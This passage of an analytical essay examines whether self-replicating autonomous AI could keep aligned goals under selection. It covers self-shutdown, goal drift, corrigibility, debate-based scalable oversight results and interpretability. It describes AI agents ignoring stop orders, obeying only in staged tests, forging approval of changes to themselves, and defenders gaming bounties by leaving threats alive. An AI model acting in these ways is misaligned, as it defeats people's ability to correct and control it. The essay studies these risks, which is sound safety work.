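Landry objected that the story assumes its conclusion, because it presupposes an AI that is aligned and stays aligned. The reader answered that the villager does not stay safe, which is the point of the story, and that killing oneself is within most people's control. The reader is right on this point, because Landry's argument is supposed to hold whatever values the builders chose, so it has to cover an AI that starts out aligned.

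Landry also replied that an AI might give up on alignment if it found alignment impossible, and pursue another goal, such as building better AIs. This doesn't follow for the villager, who can't protect his neighbours forever but can still avoid killing them. Giving up is more plausible for an AI that only partly cares about people. Ellen distinguishes an AI directed towards specified goals in particular contexts from one that cares about whatever people need, wherever they are. Ellen thinks developers could build the first kind, at least initially, but the villager is clearly the second kind.

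Ellen also gives practical reasons not to rely on self-shutdown. Selection might change the AI's control processes before the AI discovered the problem, later learning might override the rule about shutting down, or the routine might fail in unfamiliar conditions. Petillo adds that the outcome depends on when the AI reaches its conclusion. If it is still in a laboratory, it may only have to convince its operators that building it is a bad idea. If it already runs machinery worldwide, shutting down could make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would gain an immediate advantage.

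For example, suppose the AI orders a billion machine controllers to stop and one in a million ignores the order. The thousand survivors all have whatever made them ignore it, and they no longer have competition for power and parts. If they doubled every three weeks, there would be a billion of them again in about 14 months. A thousand scattered controllers might well lack some essential factory and wear out, but the AI would have to be sure of that before it ordered a shutdown.

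Petillo also describes an intermediate case. Before shutting down, an AI in a laboratory might want to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. To do that, it might have to deploy itself widely, which would expose it to the selection it was trying to avoid.

Another reader of Ellen's essay suggested that an aligned AI could schedule its own destruction and leave people a system for creating a fresh version. In the toy model of selection and removal, this works even when correction is too weak to stop variants from taking over. Variants that would take over in about 500 cycles make up less than 0.3 per cent of the parts after 200 cycles. A complete restart every 200 cycles (about 11 years at three weeks per cycle) would keep them below that level indefinitely.

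The restart would have to replace hardware as well as software. Any part that kept running after the timer expired would outlast the others, so something outside the machine population would have to enforce the schedule. If people enforced it, the system would still depend on them and so would not be fully autonomous.

### Keeping the same goals through every change

An agent has a reason to preserve almost any goal it has, even without an instinct for self-preservation. Suppose an AI that protects forests can install an update that would make it faster but indifferent to trees. Installing the update would conflict with its current goal, because fewer forests would survive.

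Wanting to keep a goal is easier than checking that a change preserves it. The forest AI would have to verify that the new version has the same goal, that it still means the same thing by "forest" after learning more biology, how it would behave in combination with the rest of the system, and that it would check its own successors just as strictly. The last condition is easy to overlook because no single change looks important. If each version accepts 1 per cent more risk than the one before, the 500th successor will accept about 145 times as much as the original.

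An AI can change its behaviour without changing its goals. Doctors stopped bleeding most of their patients when they learned that it did harm, but they still wanted to cure them. A check that rejected every change in behaviour would stop the AI from learning, while a looser check has to determine whether a change comes from better knowledge or different values.

This would be easier if an AI kept its goals in a file separate from everything it learned. A gigabyte could hold a very long description of human values, and would take up only a billionth of the storage of an AI whose programs and data filled an exabyte. The AI could keep thousands of copies and compare them regularly. But the goals of today's neural networks, so far as they have any, are spread through the same learned parameters as their knowledge.

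Landry doubts that such a small directive could steer such a large system, and compares the task to one person trying to command 100,000 people who are all shouting in an auditorium. But size matters less than this comparison suggests. A country's law against murder is only a few lines long, yet it has a large effect because police and courts apply it. An AI would likewise need parts that interpret and enforce the file, and those parts could drift even if the file never changed.

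Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a way to keep the interpreter fixed too. People would store a copy of the original AI and reload it from time to time to check whether the systems that enforce its constitution still have their original goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to give binding rulings on the US Constitution. A stored copy that runs only for these checks can't evolve in between, so it does guard against drifting goals. However, the copy's only information about the previous 300 years would come from the current systems. It would also share any blind spots of the original, so it might confirm that the systems' goals were intact while the soil slowly became toxic.

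Ellen is sceptical of any arrangement that has to last this long. *Designing for perpetual control*, a 2025 essay, compares a machine that learns forever and stays safe to a perpetual motion machine. Just as a perpetual motion machine loses energy to its surroundings, Ellen argues, the learning machine loses its tendency to work as intended. The analogy is weak because perpetual motion is impossible only for a machine with no outside source of energy. A refrigerator can stay cold for as long as someone powers and repairs it. A self-maintaining AI would also have plenty of energy to correct itself, so the analogy shows that it would have to keep doing so forever, but not that it would fail.

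Ellen also argues that some goals are inherently unstable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Ellen's "non-orthogonality thesis" is that, even if programmers could give an AI any goal at first, some goals would be less stable than others. For instance, an AI whose goal leads to its own destruction can have that goal only for a while. This is true, and it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about the goals an intelligent system could have at a given time.

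Ellen then claims that a fully autonomous AI would converge on outcomes that maintain and expand its hardware. One reader asked whether this proves too much, since it seems to imply that only survival could ever be a stable goal. Human institutions suggest that it does. Benedictine monasteries have required celibacy for about 1,500 years, although monks who follow the rule have no children. The rule survives because monasteries recruit from outside and teach it to every newcomer. An AI could similarly install a costly goal in every new machine, and the goal would last as long as machines without it had no way to multiply. Landry's argument holds only if machines without the goal eventually find a way to do so.

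### Accepting correction

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Corrigibility conflicts with goal preservation, because an AI that rejects every change to its goals will also reject its makers' attempts to fix a mistake in them. One compromise is for the AI to accept changes from authorised people and resist all others. It must then tell which changes are authorised, and a drifting part of the AI that could forge or influence people's approval would get its own changes accepted.

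Like obedience in general, corrigibility is favoured by selection or not depending on whether people can still remove systems that lack it. Suppose agents that ignore stop orders get more done and so gain 3 per cent per cycle, but people catch and delete 5 per cent of them per cycle. Their share then halves about every 35 cycles. If people lose the power to delete them, agents with the same abilities and goals double their share about every 23 cycles while they are rare.

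Even while people have that power, they can delete only the agents they see disobeying. If they test agents in staged emergencies, selection favours agents that obey in those tests, whether or not they would obey in a real emergency.

Once people lose that power, corrigibility disappears faster the more it hinders an AI's survival and reproduction. An AI that receives a stop order once a century loses almost nothing by being willing to obey, so selection against that willingness would be very weak. Disuse might be the greater danger. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their sight, partly because faulty eyes are no handicap there. A shutdown routine that nobody used could similarly break without anyone noticing. Regular drills would prevent this, as long as someone replaced the machines that failed them.

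### Weaker AI systems judging stronger ones

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is trying to expose it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on specialised topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, and people without expert knowledge picked one before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When a single AI adviser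 argued for one assigned answer instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Using more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than the reverse. In diverse panels, they more often switched to the right answer. This is direct evidence that several similar overseers are not much safer than one.

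Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic can help a weaker model judge a stronger one when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. In their experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, judges checked much less once a critic was present and treated its opinion as evidence. Adding an overseer can therefore make the existing one less careful.

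Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures this gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91 per cent. It estimates how often chains of oversight, in which each AI supervises a stronger one, would succeed in four games at a gap of 400 points.

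| Oversight game | Estimated success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further when the supervised systems are stronger. Even in debate, the chance of succeeding five times in a row would be under 4 per cent if the attempts were independent. Supervision is more likely to succeed when the capability gap is smaller, so developers would have to increase capability in small steps and make each new system trustworthy before it supervised the next.

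Weak overseers can do better when they quickly find out what went wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports violation rates of 9.7 and 10.9 per cent for a stronger, adversarial agent, against a target of 10 per cent, but its main guarantee assumes that the overseers observe the exact loss after each step. They would not get that feedback from a factory whose waste kills people a century later. The debate experiments also used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, and nobody has a list of correct answers about the long-term effects of an industrial system.

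### Looking inside the network

Interpretability examines the computations that produce an AI's outputs, so it could help an overseer that can't judge the outputs themselves. It is most promising for detecting deliberate deception, since a system that plans to deceive has to represent the plan somewhere. Ellen points out that this is hard even in a network that no longer changes, because a single artificial neuron can encode several features, and the input determines which of them matters. Interpretability also can't reveal an effect that the network doesn't represent, such as a slow leak from a machine that selection happened to favour.

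How developers respond to a warning also matters. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of harmful variants and never raises a false alarm. If 1 per cent of new variants are harmful, only about one in 10,000 of those that pass will be harmful. If 90 per cent are harmful, about one in 12 of those that pass will be. Developers who discard each flagged variant and try again until one passes would therefore end up with a harmful variant far more often in the second case, even with the same detector. They would be safer if they treated frequent warnings as a reason to change how they produce the variants. They could also keep a second detector that they never use to choose variants, so that selection has less chance to favour variants that evade it.

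### Defenders that can drift

Boudry expects domesticated AI systems to hunt feral ones. If these defenders became a permanent population, they would resemble an immune system. Ellen argues that the body has an advantage over them, because evolution favours immune defences. The barrier that protects the testes from viruses, for example, exists because ancestors who had it left more healthy children. Evolution would not favour AI defenders that protected only people.

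Defenders can also become a threat. Immune cells multiply when they recognise an invader, so they are under selection within the body. Some attack healthy tissue, as in autoimmune diseases, and others multiply without limit, as in leukaemia. AI defenders that learned and copied themselves would pose the same risk. How people rewarded them would matter too. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, so some rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. If defenders received more computing power for each feral program they removed, selection would favour defenders that left a few running.

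Defenders might also learn bad habits from one another, as agents in Vaid's experiments learned to cheat. Some models resisted this much better than others, so a defence force of different models would be less likely to fail all at once. This fits what Carro and colleagues found about diverse panels.

The body limits drift among its defenders partly because each person builds a new immune system from inherited genes. Children don't inherit their parents' immune cells, so a leukaemia almost always ends with the person who has it. People or a fixed core could similarly rebuild AI defenders from a stored master copy. The defenders' own goals would then not need an endless series of controllers, as long as the master copy was sound and nothing interfered with the rebuilding. But new defenders would not recognise threats newer than the master copy, just as newborn babies are vulnerable to many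 infections. The time between rebuilds would have to be long enough for the defenders to learn about new threats, but short enough that selection had not changed them much.
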